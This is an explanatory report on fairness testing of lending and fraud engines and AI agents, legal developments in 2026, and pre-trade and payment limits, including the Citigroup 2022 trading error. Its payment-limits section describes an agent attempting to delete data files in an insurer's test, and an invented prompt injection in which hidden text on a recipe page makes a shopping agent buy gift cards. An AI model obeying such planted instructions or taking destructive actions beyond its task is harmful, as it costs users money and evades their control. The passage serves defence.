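The woman who applied for an $8,000 loan lost points for her card balances and for her seven months in the job. With a complete record, the lender can prove that these facts decided her case. But the record of one case cannot show whether short job tenure leads to refusals more often for women than for men, perhaps because more women have recently returned from a career break. If it does, the scorecard has a disparate impact, meaning that it disadvantages a protected group even though it applies the same rules to everyone. Replaying her application would produce the same refusal whether or not the scorecard is fair, so the lender has to compare thousands of decisions.

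A single decision record is enough to show unfair treatment only when the model uses group membership directly. In 2018, Finland's discrimination tribunal ruled on a lender's refusal to give a man credit for an online purchase. The lender's scoring system gave points for sex, first language, age and place of residence, and he would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The tribunal prohibited the practice under threat of a 100,000-euro fine. Leaving out such inputs prevents this direct use, but a model can still infer much of the same information from other data.

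### Decisions that need testing

Lenders have traditionally concentrated on loan approvals, but Regulation B, the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, also covers servicing, collection and the alteration or termination of credit. An engine that cuts a customer's card limit therefore comes under the same rule as one that refuses her a new card. A fraud block on her current account generally does not, because it involves no credit.

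The FSB reports that payment firms use AI heavily to check identities and analyse customers' behaviour. An identity check may fail more often for names that officials have transliterated from another alphabet in several ways. A fraud engine may freeze the accounts of people who regularly send money to relatives abroad.

| Decision | What to compare between groups | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
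| Loan refusal | Approval rates, and defaults among approved applicants | The lender never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid |
| Fraud block | Share of genuine payments blocked | Wrong blocks come to light mainly through complaints |
| Account freeze | Share of innocent customers frozen, and hours until release | There are few cases in each group |
| Credit-limit cut | Share of customers cut, and by how much, at similar repayment records | Many customers don't notice for months |
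| Price negotiated by an agent | Average price at similar risk | Customers bargain differently |

Complaints are a poor guide to whether fraud blocks are fair, because some groups may complain less. A bank can get better data by having staff check a random sample of blocks in each group.

### Three measures and the four-fifths mark

The adverse impact ratio compares how often two groups get the favourable outcome:

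adverse impact ratio = (approved in group B / applicants in group B) ÷ (approved in group A / applicants in group A).

In an invented example, a lender approves 6,000 of 10,000 applicants from group A and 900 of 2,000 from group B. The approval rates are 0.60 and 0.45, so the ratio of group B's rate to group A's is 0.75.

The ratio of 0.75 is below four fifths, or 0.80, the threshold US federal agencies adopted in 1978 to decide when to look more closely at an employer's hiring. Analysts also use it for lending, where it has no legal force of its own. A ratio on either side of 0.80 does not prove whether the lender complied with the law.

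The ratio also ignores the number of applicants. If the lender had approved 9 of 20 people from group B, the ratio would again be 0.75. But if every applicant from group B really had a 60% chance, as in group A, a result that low would still occur about 13% of the time. With 900 of 2,000, chance is not a plausible explanation. (Small groups also make a live alarm slower to notice a gap.)

For rare events, the choice of outcome matters more than the mark. Suppose a fraud engine wrongly blocks 200 of 100,000 genuine payments from group A and 80 of 20,000 from group B. It lets through 99.8% and 99.6% of them, and the ratio of those shares is 0.998, which looks perfect. Yet customers in group B suffer wrong blocks twice as often. An error-rate gap shows this directly:

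error-rate gap = (wrong blocks in B / genuine payments in B) − (wrong blocks in A / genuine payments in A),

which is 0.4% − 0.2% = 0.2 percentage points.

Prices and scores need a measure for amounts. The standardised mean difference is

(average in B − average in A) / standard deviation across all customers,

where the standard deviation describes how widely the amounts vary. If an agent negotiates average interest rates of 9.6% for group B and 9.2% for group A, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the result is 0.2. Statisticians usually call that small, but it costs a group B borrower about $80 a year on a $20,000 loan.

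These measures can conflict. If 10% of group A and 30% of group B would default, a model that predicts every default correctly approves 90% of group A and 70% of group B. The ratio of approval rates is 0.78, although the model makes no errors. A lender could raise the ratio to 1 only by refusing people who would repay or approving people who would not. The lender therefore needs to decide which measure suits each decision before the test, since afterwards it could report whichever looks best.

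### When nobody has recorded the group

American mortgage lenders have to ask applicants for their race, ethnicity and sex. For most other consumer credit, Regulation B largely forbids lenders to ask, so an analyst has to estimate these characteristics.

The usual method for race and ethnicity is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines an applicant's surname with her address. For each group it computes

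P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group),

and scales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname belong to group B and 40% to group A. Her neighbourhood is home to one in 1,000 of the country's group B and one in 4,000 of its group A. The two products are 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.0006 and 0.4 × 0.00025 = 0.0001, so the estimated probability that she belongs to group B is 0.0006/0.0007, or 86%. The formula assumes that, within a group, surnames do not vary by area, which is only roughly true.

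Errors in these estimates can hide a gap. Return to the lender with approval rates of 0.60 and 0.45, and suppose that 90% of the people whom the software assigns to group A really belong to it, but only 70% of those it assigns to group B do. If the mistakes have nothing to do with creditworthiness, the analyst will measure

- for supposed group A: 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.585
- for supposed group B: 0.7 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.495

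The measured ratio is about 0.85, so a lender whose true ratio is 0.75 appears to clear the four-fifths mark.

The method can also overstate the gap, because it identifies members of group B most reliably where many of them live together. If those areas are poorer, the people it identifies have lower approval rates than the rest of their group. Counting the woman as 0.86 of a person in group B and 0.14 in group A, instead of assigning her to one group, avoids an arbitrary cut-off but can still overstate the gap.

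The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the agencies that enforce American credit law, objects to the method altogether. Its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, issued in August 2026, cites criticism of the method's "high error rates for racial minorities". The agency complains that enforcers have to infer discrimination from a disparity that is itself inferred from names and addresses. This is a fair objection to treating an estimated ratio as proof, but a less persuasive reason for a lender not to test for disparities. A lender that also makes mortgages can check the method by running it on its mortgage applicants and comparing the estimates with the race they reported.

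Better records could replace estimates, but the CFPB has reduced the data it requires on small-business lending. Its May 2026 rule dropped the reporting of prices and reasons for refusal, along with the finer categories of race and ethnicity.

### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

A less discriminatory alternative is another model that serves the same business purpose with a smaller gap between groups. Such models often exist because many formulas predict default about equally well but approve partly different people.

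The lender starts by measuring its current model on past applications. It then removes inputs one at a time and retrains the model to find those that greatly widen the gap between groups but add little accuracy. It can also replace an input with a more direct one, such as using the applicant's own record of paying rent instead of her neighbourhood, or have the training software penalise differences between groups. Finally, it tests the best candidates on applications not used in the search, because among several hundred candidates, a few will show a small gap by luck.

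This table continues the invented example. Each model approves 6,900 of the 12,000 applicants.

| Model | Approved in A | Approved in B | Adverse impact ratio | Expected defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 6,000 | 900 | 0.75 | 276 |
| One input removed | 5,900 | 1,000 | 0.85 | 283 |
| Retrained with a penalty | 5,800 | 1,100 | 0.95 | 338 |

The second model approves 100 more people in group B with seven extra defaults, a difference that may be due to chance. A lender would struggle to justify keeping the current model. The third leads to 62 extra defaults, and no statistical test can determine whether that is acceptable. The default figures are uncertain because the alternatives approve people the lender used to refuse, and it has no repayment history for them. To improve the estimates, it can buy credit-bureau data on how these people repaid other lenders or approve a small trial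 group.

The analyst uses group membership only to compare the models, and the live model never receives it. Giving group B a lower cut-off would close the gap quickly, but it would treat people differently because of their group, which the law already forbids.

An agent has no fixed list of inputs to remove, but the lender can change its instructions, withdraw a tool such as web search, or let the agent collect facts and leave the decision to a scorecard. The last option also makes later searches much faster, since a scorecard can rescore 12,000 applications in seconds.

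### Paired tests for agents

Testers can start paired testing before an agent launches, when it has not yet made any of the thousands of decisions that adverse impact ratios require. They copy a complete application, change one signal of group membership, such as the first name, and check whether the agent treats the two copies differently.

One run per copy is enough for a conventional credit model. Quick, Colter and colleagues explain in *The Next Wave Arrives* (2025) that such models return the same output for the same input. An agent may give different answers to the same input, so comparing a single pair of runs can suggest bias that does not exist.

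Repeating the runs separates bias from random variation. Suppose testers choose 200 applications and run each one ten times under each of two names, which gives 2,000 runs per name. The agent approves 1,400 with the first name (70%) and 1,320 with the second (66%). Random variation alone would typically produce a difference of about 1.5 percentage points, so a 4-point gap is good evidence that the name matters. The testers should also compare two identical copies of each application. If those results differ by 4 points as well, something is wrong with the setup, perhaps because the model was updated halfway through the test.

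Two hundred applications with ten runs each are better than one application with 2,000 runs, because the agent may react to a name only in certain cases. Most of the applications should be near the borderline, since an agent will approve an excellent application under any name. Testers also need several names per group, because a single name may suggest an age or a social class as well as an ethnic group. If they test twenty signals at the usual 5% level, they should expect about one false alarm.

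The agent's tools complicate this test. If the agent searches the web for the applicant, the second name brings up different pages. Testers can check whether the language model reacts to the name itself by supplying the same stored tool replies in both runs. They then need a second round with live tools to find out whether the search introduces bias. For an agent that negotiates prices, they also need a scripted customer who makes the same offers every time, because otherwise the two customers will bargain differently.

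Researchers have run such tests on language models, though mostly on old ones. In a 2024 working paper, Donald Bowen, McKay Price, Luke Stein and Ke Yang took real mortgage applications, varied the stated race and credit score, and asked models from three leading companies whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. The models recommended more refusals and higher rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher to get the same approval rate. The gap was largest for weaker applications. Telling the models to decide without bias eliminated the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates.

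Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic had found nearly the opposite in 2023. They took 70 kinds of decision, including loans, and varied the person's age, sex and race to produce 9,450 questions for Claude 2. Without corrective instructions, the model tended to favour women and non-white people and to disfavour people over 60. The two studies used different models, questions and wording, and any of these could explain the contrast. A lender therefore cannot assume it knows which groups its own agent favours, or by how much.

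Stating the applicant's race outright, as the mortgage study did, also makes the test artificial, because a lender would normally keep it from the agent. Paired tests find only unequal treatment. An agent that ignores names completely may still mark down applicants for every gap in employment and so refuse more mothers, so the lender still needs the ratios once the agent is live.

### Apple Card and Earnest

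In November 2019, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his credit limit on the Apple Card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak said there was a similar difference between his limit and his wife's. Many people concluded that the algorithm used by Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, discriminated against women.

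New York's Department of Financial Services reported in March 2021 that it had examined underwriting data for nearly 400,000 New York applicants and found no violation of fair lending law. Women and men with similar credit records generally got similar results. The bank could point to lawful factors, such as income, debts and credit scores, for the decisions that drew individual complaints. Many couples had assumed that shared finances entitled them to equal credit limits, but lenders look at each spouse's own credit history, and someone who mainly uses a partner's card may have little. The department did criticise the card's customer service and lack of transparency.

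Without the other applications for comparison, two credit limits in one household were almost no evidence of unfair treatment, though they had looked like strong evidence. The finding still depends on what counts as a similar credit record. If wives have thinner credit histories because couples put accounts in the husband's name, comparing only people with similar histories hides that disadvantage.

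The second case shows how much this choice can matter. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the company's model for refinancing student loans used the Cohort Default Rate until September 2017. The US Department of Education publishes this figure, which is the average rate at which a college's borrowers default. Using the rate penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, in both approvals and loan terms. An analyst who compared only applicants from colleges with similar default rates would have missed this effect.

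The state also alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact. Until June 2023, the software automatically refused applicants without at least a green card, before assessing whether they could repay. Until 2018, employees could override the model without a written policy for exceptions, and might offer better terms to an applicant with a job at a top law firm. Earnest designed a later model partly to reproduce those decisions. The company's policy required written confirmation that each new criterion complied with fair lending law, but its compliance officer never received any. The state also accused Earnest of giving refused applicants inaccurate reasons.

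Earnest denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them. The settlement contains no approval rates, so outsiders cannot judge how large the gap was. The state may spend the $2.5 million on affected consumers but does not have to. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) stresses artificial intelligence, but the refinancing model was initially a scorecard with inputs and weights chosen by people.

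The state objected to Earnest's use of the college variable as well as its failure to test it. It alleged that every use of the variable broke federal credit law, and Earnest must never use it or a college's rank again. Hudson Cook's *No AI Law?*, a law firm's commentary, is therefore only partly right in treating the case as an objection to the lack of testing alone.

The settlement is a practical template for a testing programme. Earnest must test its models and automatic refusal rules every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. For each application, it must keep a record of the inputs, the prediction, how it used the prediction, the decision, any price offered and whether the borrower later repaid. It must also document each underwriting decision and keep the documents for four years. A lender that uses an agent should add new prompts,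 tools and policy documents to the events that trigger a test.

### American law in late 2026

For decades, Regulation B recognised disparate impact through its "effects test". A lender could break the law without intending to discriminate if a practice harmed one group more than others and the lender could not justify it. On 22 April 2026, the CFPB removed the test and stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which the regulation implements, does not authorise such claims. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the bureau received roughly 64,500 comments, most opposed, and adopted its proposal unchanged. The rule took effect on 21 July.

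According to Legal 500's *CFPB Releases Annual Fair Lending Report For 2025* (2026), the CFPB had already closed every open examination and investigation that relied on disparate impact. In its August statement, the FTC said it will not pursue such claims "in any context". Both agencies were following an executive order of April 2025.

Two lawsuits challenge the CFPB's rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs filed the first in Washington in May. Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, sell fairness analysis to lenders, so they have a commercial interest in the old test. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a blog by lawyers who advise lenders, notes that the plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case proceeds. Written arguments run until 12 January 2027. *CFPB Says Anti-Bias Rule Rollback Tracks Fair Lending Law* (Perera, 2026) reports that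 the bureau asked the judge in November to uphold the rule, calling the challenge largely a disagreement about policy. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second lawsuit in Boston on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from the plaintiffs' lawyers.

The legal question is whether Congress meant ECOA to cover discriminatory effects. The Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics, but lacks the wording about effects that courts have relied on in employment and housing law. The old regulation cited the Act's legislative history as evidence that Congress intended the employment test to apply to credit. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the case to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the conservative majority may well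 side with the bureau.

If the bureau loses, lenders who relied on its rule may still be protected. National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor* notes that the Act protects anyone who follows an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. What counts as good faith is uncertain, and the protection does not cover claims under other laws.

One of those is the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that it allows disparate-impact claims. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026) reports that the housing department, HUD, proposed in January to repeal its own test for these claims and leave the details to the courts. HUD had not finalised the repeal by August, and a repeal would not overturn the Supreme Court's ruling.

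States have moved in the opposite direction. An Illinois law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 bans lending criteria or methods with a discriminatory effect unless they are necessary for a substantial, legitimate interest that no less discriminatory practice could serve. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Illinois Enacts Disparate Impact Standard for Credit Decisions* (2026) says the law may cover pricing methods and fraud-prevention tools as well as credit scores. The lender must show that no less discriminatory alternative exists, whereas HUD's test requires the person complaining to show that one does. The Illinois law also does not expressly say that the alternative must be cost-effective. Read literally, it could make even the third model in the table compulsory, despite its 62 extra defaults. LexBlog's *Illinois Prohibits Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2026) predicts that state agencies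 and courts will settle the exact burden of proof.

California, New York and New Jersey also apply disparate impact to lending in various forms, and Massachusetts could probably bring much of the Earnest case again under its own consumer law. A nationwide lender therefore has little to gain from abandoning its tests. It should keep the results of its search for alternatives, because it will need them to defend itself in Illinois.

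Federal law still prohibits unequal treatment, including the deliberate use of a neutral factor as a stand-in for race. The law is less clear when a language model marks down an application because of a name and nobody at the lender intended it. A lender that has seen this in a paired test and launches the agent anyway will find it hard to claim it did not know.

### Britain and the European Union

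Britain's Equality Act 2010 forbids indirect discrimination by anyone who provides a service to the public, so it covers fraud blocks and account freezes as well as loans. A customer has to show that a practice puts her, and others who share her protected characteristic, at a particular disadvantage. The firm then has to prove that the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The firm will probably fail if another model would work as well and disadvantage the group less. The Act makes an exception for age in financial services, provided that any risk assessment uses relevant information from a reliable source. The FCA's Consumer Duty separately requires firms to monitor whether some groups of customers get worse results than others.

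EU directives forbid indirect discrimination in services on grounds of sex and of racial or ethnic origin. Protection on grounds of religion or disability comes mostly from national law. In a Bulgarian case of 2015, an electricity company had placed its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district, supposedly to prevent tampering. The EU's Court of Justice held that a shopkeeper who was not Roma could rely on the ban because she suffered the same disadvantage. A company whose engine treats every customer in a neighbourhood as a fraud risk might face similar claims from all of them.

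Data protection law makes testing harder in Europe. Ethnicity is specially protected information, so most firms do not hold it. The AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems, which include credit scoring, process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. British law has a comparable provision for monitoring equality. Sex and age do not have this protection, and most banks already know both, so they can test for unfair gaps by sex or age without having to estimate either.

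### The dispute over disparate impact

The FTC's statement makes the fullest case against disparate impact. It argues that a gap at one lender may reflect differences in income or education that the lender did not cause, and that almost any criterion affects some groups more than others. It quotes the law professor Gail Heriot, who has offered $10,000 to the favourite charity of anyone who can show her a job requirement from a real case that affects all groups equally, and has never had to pay. The statement also argues that firms that fear being sued will adjust their decisions until the racial proportions look right, and that this is itself discrimination. It adds that these firms risk being branded racist without any evidence of a racist motive.

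Heriot's offer shows that a gap alone proves very little, but the old test also let a lender justify its practice. The FTC replies that this defence often gives little protection. It supports the claim with opinions from judges and commentators, mostly about jobs and housing, and gives no figures for lenders.

Defenders of disparate impact liability argue that it uncovers discrimination that would otherwise stay hidden because evidence of intent is hard to find. The National Fair Housing Alliance adds that removing it makes harmful lending algorithms more likely. The FTC answers that judges have decades of experience in recognizing false excuses. That experience helps when a loan officer is hiding a motive, but a model trained on past defaults has no motive, and its developers may never have thought about race. A law that prohibits only intentional discrimination would therefore miss most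 of what can go wrong in an autonomous engine. Whether that is a gap in the law depends on whether discrimination means a bad motive or an avoidable disadvantage, which better statistics will not settle.

The objection about racial balancing is harder to dismiss. A lender that searches for a less discriminatory alternative chooses between models partly by their racial results, even though the chosen model scores everyone by the same formula. Justice Antonin Scalia warned in a 2009 employment case that disparate-impact laws put "a racial thumb on the scales" and would eventually conflict with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. His warning applies most strongly to the third model in the table, where the lender accepts 62 more defaults to narrow the gap. It is much weaker against the second, where the lender drops an input that barely improved its predictions. It would be odd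 to insist that the lender keep refusing 100 people in group B to avoid seven defaults, a difference that may be due to chance.

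## Limits and alarms that work before a person can react

A lender that finds an unfair gap after 12,000 applications has already refused the people it disadvantaged. Trading and payment faults leave even less time to respond. A faulty algorithm can send thousands of orders while somebody reads the first alert, and TechCentral quotes the FSB's warning that the risks of autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed". A firm therefore has to decide in advance how much harm its software can do before anyone responds. Limits block an action even when nobody is watching, while alarms detect a change and help only if a person or program acts on them.

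### One order through a trading firm's limits

A pre-trade control is an automatic check that can block an order before it reaches the market. In an invented example, an algorithm is supposed to buy 2,000 shares at €50 each, for a total of €100,000.

| Control | Limit | A fault it stops | A fault it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order value | €1 million | 200,000 shares instead of 2,000 | Thousands of orders of the right size |
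| Price collar | 3% either side of the last price | A bid of €500 instead of €50 | An unwanted purchase at the market price |
| Rate | 50 orders a second | A loop that sends 5,000 a second | A loop that sends 50 a second |
| Total exposure | €20 million of shares and open orders | A loop at any speed, once it reaches €20 million | Any loss on the first €20 million |

Suppose a bug stops the algorithm from registering its purchases, so it keeps sending the same order. Each order has the right size and price. At 50 orders a second, the algorithm buys €5 million of shares every second and hits the exposure limit after four seconds. Without that limit, it would buy €300 million in a minute. If the firm then has to sell its €20 million of shares at 5% less than it paid, it loses €1 million. The exposure limit is the only one of the four that lets the firm estimate its worst loss beforehand.

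The software has to count orders toward the limit when it sends them. If the limit counts only confirmed trades and the exchange's confirmations arrive two seconds late, the software sends another €10 million of orders in the meantime. The firm also has to decide what happens when a check can't run. A price collar needs a recent price, so if the price feed fails, the safe choice is to reject the order.

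Tight limits also cost money because they block genuine trades, especially when prices move quickly. Traders then ask for higher limits, which somebody has to remember to lower again.

### What trading law requires

In the United States, the SEC's 2010 market access rule ended some brokers' practice of letting clients send orders to an exchange under the broker's name without any checks. A broker must now have automatic controls that block orders that would exceed a total credit or capital threshold, and reject orders that are too large, badly priced or apparent duplicates. The broker itself generally has to control these checks, so clients cannot switch them off. Its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. Each broker sets its own limits. The rule was already in force when faulty software nearly bankrupted the broker Knight Capital in 2012.

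The European Commission's regulation of 2017 lists the controls more precisely: price collars, maximum order values, maximum volumes and a cap on the number of messages. Firms must count every order towards their limits as soon as they send it. They also need a throttle that disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions and keeps it off until a designated employee turns it back on. In the example above, the throttle could stop the loop before the exposure limit did. Real-time alerts must appear within five seconds of the event.

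The regulation also covers trades that a firm wants to make despite a block. The firm may release a blocked order only for that specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk department must first verify the order, and a designated person must authorise it.

The FCA, which applies the same rules in Britain, published a review in August 2025 of algorithmic trading controls at firms that trade with their own money. It found improvements since its 2018 review. But at some firms, compliance staff knew too little about the algorithms to challenge the people who built them, and the annual self-assessments had gaps. The law lets firms set their own limits, so those assessments are often the only time anyone checks whether a limit is still sensible.

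### One agent payment through its limits

In another invented example, a customer lets an agent buy groceries. Her mandate names two supermarkets, allows up to £60 per payment and £150 a week, and expires after four weeks. The agent reads a recipe page on which a criminal has hidden an instruction to buy a £500 gift card from another shop. The payment fails because the shop is not on the list and the amount is too high. A better-informed criminal might ask for £50 gift cards from one of the two supermarkets. Three payments go through and the fourth fails, so she loses £150 that week, or £600 if nobody notices before the mandate expires. With no expiry date, the same weekly limit would allow a loss of £7,800 in a year.

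As with AP2's checks, her bank or card provider has to enforce these limits in ordinary software, because the hidden text could override an instruction to the agent such as "never spend more than £60".

Suppose an agent with a weekly limit of £150 has spent £100 and starts two payments of £40 at the same moment. The software checks each payment against the remaining £50 and approves both, which brings the week's total to £180. To prevent this, the software must deduct the first £40 before it checks the second payment. An agent may also start other agents to do part of the work. Giving each of three helpers its own £150 would triple the limit, so they must all draw on one budget.

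The same reasoning applies to access in general. The FSB's June draft recommends "least privilege" for agents and any sub-agents, meaning only the permissions their task requires. It also mentions systems that grant and withdraw permissions in real time according to a user's behaviour, device or location. In the insurer's test that DIGIT described, an agent tried to delete data files. Such an attempt does no damage if the agent has no permission to delete anything, even if nobody is watching.

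Payment networks could also enforce limits. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, suggests adapting the money-laundering and sanctions checks that banks and card networks already use to restrict certain payments. It argues that enforcement need not be perfect as long as agents depend on a few central networks. Agents may not remain dependent on them, because protocols such as x402 already let agents pay from cryptocurrency wallets.

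None of these limits would have helped the customer whose agent bought size 8 shoes for 95 dollars, because they reduce the loss from a bad decision but do not detect one.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

On the morning of a British bank holiday, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm wanted to sell European shares worth $58 million to offset part of a client's trade. A spreadsheet tool for building baskets of shares was unavailable, so the trader used the order-entry system directly. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index instead of the field for dollars. Because each unit was worth about $7,684, the 349 orders the system created totaled $444 billion.

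The trader then checked a field that normally shows the value of the basket. A price feed had failed and the software had used −1 as the price, so the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

At 08:56 a window appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) lists 65 warnings for hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and 646 for soft blocks, which a trader can. (The Prudential Regulation Authority, or PRA, is the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and large trading firms.) The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without scrolling. A last window showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

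| What happened to the orders | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks at order entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after selling had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never stopped by any control | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Before the trader cancelled the basket, the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares across 13 countries. The main reason the total was not far higher is that the trader had chosen an algorithm that spreads its sales over the day. Nobody had meant that choice as a safety measure, but it probably did more to limit the sales than the firm's monitoring did.

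At 09:07 the trader checked a separate risk system, expecting a position of plus $1.075 billion, and found one of minus $800 million that was growing quickly. The trader needed several attempts to cancel, and succeeded at 09:10:30. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside Britain had fallen to just over 4% below its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million.

The trading system generated 284 alerts about unusually large orders in six seconds, but the team that normally watched them was on leave and had passed the job to a desk that mostly dealt with outside clients. While the orders were executing, this desk called other traders and read the news to find out why the market was falling. A second monitoring team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent an email at 09:31, twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled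 everything, and followed up four hours later.

A hard block on the total value of a basket would have stopped all 349 orders. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but the firm had not introduced it in London. Another control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by a set percentage. Staff had raised this threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and did not review it until after the incident. The PRA also criticised the firm for testing its systems one at a time, without following an order through all of them.

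The FCA fined Citigroup £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. According to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA, this was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. The PRA considered the failings worse because it had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018, as had the firm's own auditors.

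### Why a warning is not a limit

At three seconds per warning, the trader would have needed about 36 minutes to read all 711. Both regulators criticised the design of the window, and a better one might have helped the trader catch the mistake, but it would not have been a reliable safeguard. The trader also clicked "OK" on the last confirmation, which showed a single total of about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount. The hard blocks cancelled $248 billion of orders without requiring anyone to read anything.

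Soft warnings are still useful because a hard block has to be higher than the largest trade the firm might want to make, so it can't catch moderate mistakes. After the incident, Citigroup gave London the same basket limit as New York, $4 billion, 69 times the basket the trader had meant to sell. A mistaken basket of $3 billion would pass that limit, although the firm also cut the limit on each order from $2 billion to $250 million and would now cancel orders for more than 95% of a share's average daily volume. For trades that are large but possible, the European procedure of having somebody else verify the order seems better than asking the trader again.

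An earlier mistake at the same firm involved a real limit. In May 2018, a client wanted to move a block of shares from another bank, so Citigroup had to buy and sell 3.5 million shares at the same closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff split the purchase into two smaller orders and sent one for 2 million shares without a price limit. They did not notice in time that the exchange had also rejected the sale, partly because their software listed alerts in order of arrival rather than by size. The one-sided purchase pushed up the closing price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. Splitting an order is an ordinary way to comply with a cap on order size, so a firm needs a separate limit to control the total.

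Soft warnings are even less effective when software receives them. An agent that can answer "Are you sure?" will often answer yes and continue, because answering is just another step toward its goal.

### How quickly an alarm can notice a fault

Most faults do not exceed any limit. A fraud engine that declines too many payments makes ordinary decisions, only too many of one kind, and the bank has to notice a change in the rate. Take an invented engine that makes 200 decisions a second and normally declines 2% of payments. Even when nothing is wrong, the share it declines varies by chance. The standard error, which measures this variation for *n* decisions at a normal rate *p*, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Suppose the alarm goes off when the measured rate is five standard errors above normal. If the true rate rises by *d*, the measured rate reaches that threshold, on average, after

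*n* = 25 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*² decisions.

For a rise from 2% to 6%, this is 25 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.04², or about 306.

| Change | Decisions needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| All customers, from 2% to 6% | 306 | 1.5 seconds |
| All customers, from 2% to 2.4% | 30,600 | 2.5 minutes |
| A group of 5% of customers, from 2% to 2.4%, counted separately | 30,600 in that group | 51 minutes |
| The same group, visible only in the overall rate | 12.25 million | 17 hours |

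A rise one tenth as large takes a hundred times as many decisions to detect, because *d* is squared. The group in the last two rows makes only ten of the 200 payments a second, so detecting the fault takes 51 minutes even when the bank counts that group separately. The fault raises the overall rate only from 2% to 2.02%, so if the bank watches only that rate, most of a day passes before the alarm goes off. A bank can easily count by region, phone type or app language, but usually not by ethnicity.

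The formula assumes that the bank starts counting when the fault begins, but the bank does not know when that is. If the software instead averages over the past hour, the normal decisions in that hour dilute the bad ones, and a jump to 6% takes about 74 seconds to trigger the alarm instead of 1.5. If it averages over the past five seconds, it detects the jump quickly but almost never detects a rise to 2.4%.

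Sequential tests are designed for continuous checking, so nobody has to choose a period. A common one, CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), keeps a running score that cannot fall below zero. To detect a jump to 6%, each declined payment adds ln(0.06/0.02), or 1.10, and each accepted payment adds ln(0.94/0.98), or −0.042. Each number is the logarithm of how much more likely that result is at a rate of 6% than at the normal 2%. At the normal rate, the score falls by 0.019 per decision on average, so it stays near zero. At 6%, it rises by 0.027 per decision on average and reaches an alarm level of 20 after about 750 decisions, or just under four seconds.

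With an alarm level of 20, false alarms are on average at least *e*²⁰ (about 485 million) decisions apart. This engine makes that many in four weeks. A second score, tuned to a rate of 2.4%, detects that rise after about 52,000 decisions, or a little over four minutes. Both scores take longer than the times in the table, but neither requires knowing when the fault began.

### What false alarms cost

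If the engine checks every batch of 306 decisions, or about 56,000 batches a day, an alarm set at five standard errors will produce about one false alarm a day. The exact binomial calculation gives a chance of about one in 57,000 that a normal batch exceeds this limit. The usual bell-curve approximation gives about one in 3.5 million, or one false alarm every two months, but it is unreliable for extreme results when events are rare, as declines are. At two standard errors, there would be more than a thousand false alarms a day.

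Real payments are harder to monitor than this calculation suggests because they are not independent. When criminals test a list of stolen cards, the engine rightly declines hundreds of payments in a row. The higher decline rate sets off the alarm, and somebody has to find out whether the engine or the incoming payments have changed. The normal rate may also differ at night or on payday, so the bank needs a separate baseline for each.

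Staff who receive a false alarm every day learn to ignore alarms. If the alarm restricts the engine automatically, each false one also inconveniences customers. A bank can reduce the number of false alarms by raising the alarm level, which delays the detection of large faults only slightly. Raising the CUSUM level from 10 to 20 would detect a jump to 6% about two seconds later, and about 15 more customers would be wrongly declined. The guaranteed average gap between false alarms would grow from less than two minutes to four weeks, though the real gap at level 10 would be longer than the guaranteed one. It makes sense to use a lower level to notify staff and a higher one to act automatically, for example by lowering the largest amount an agent may pay.

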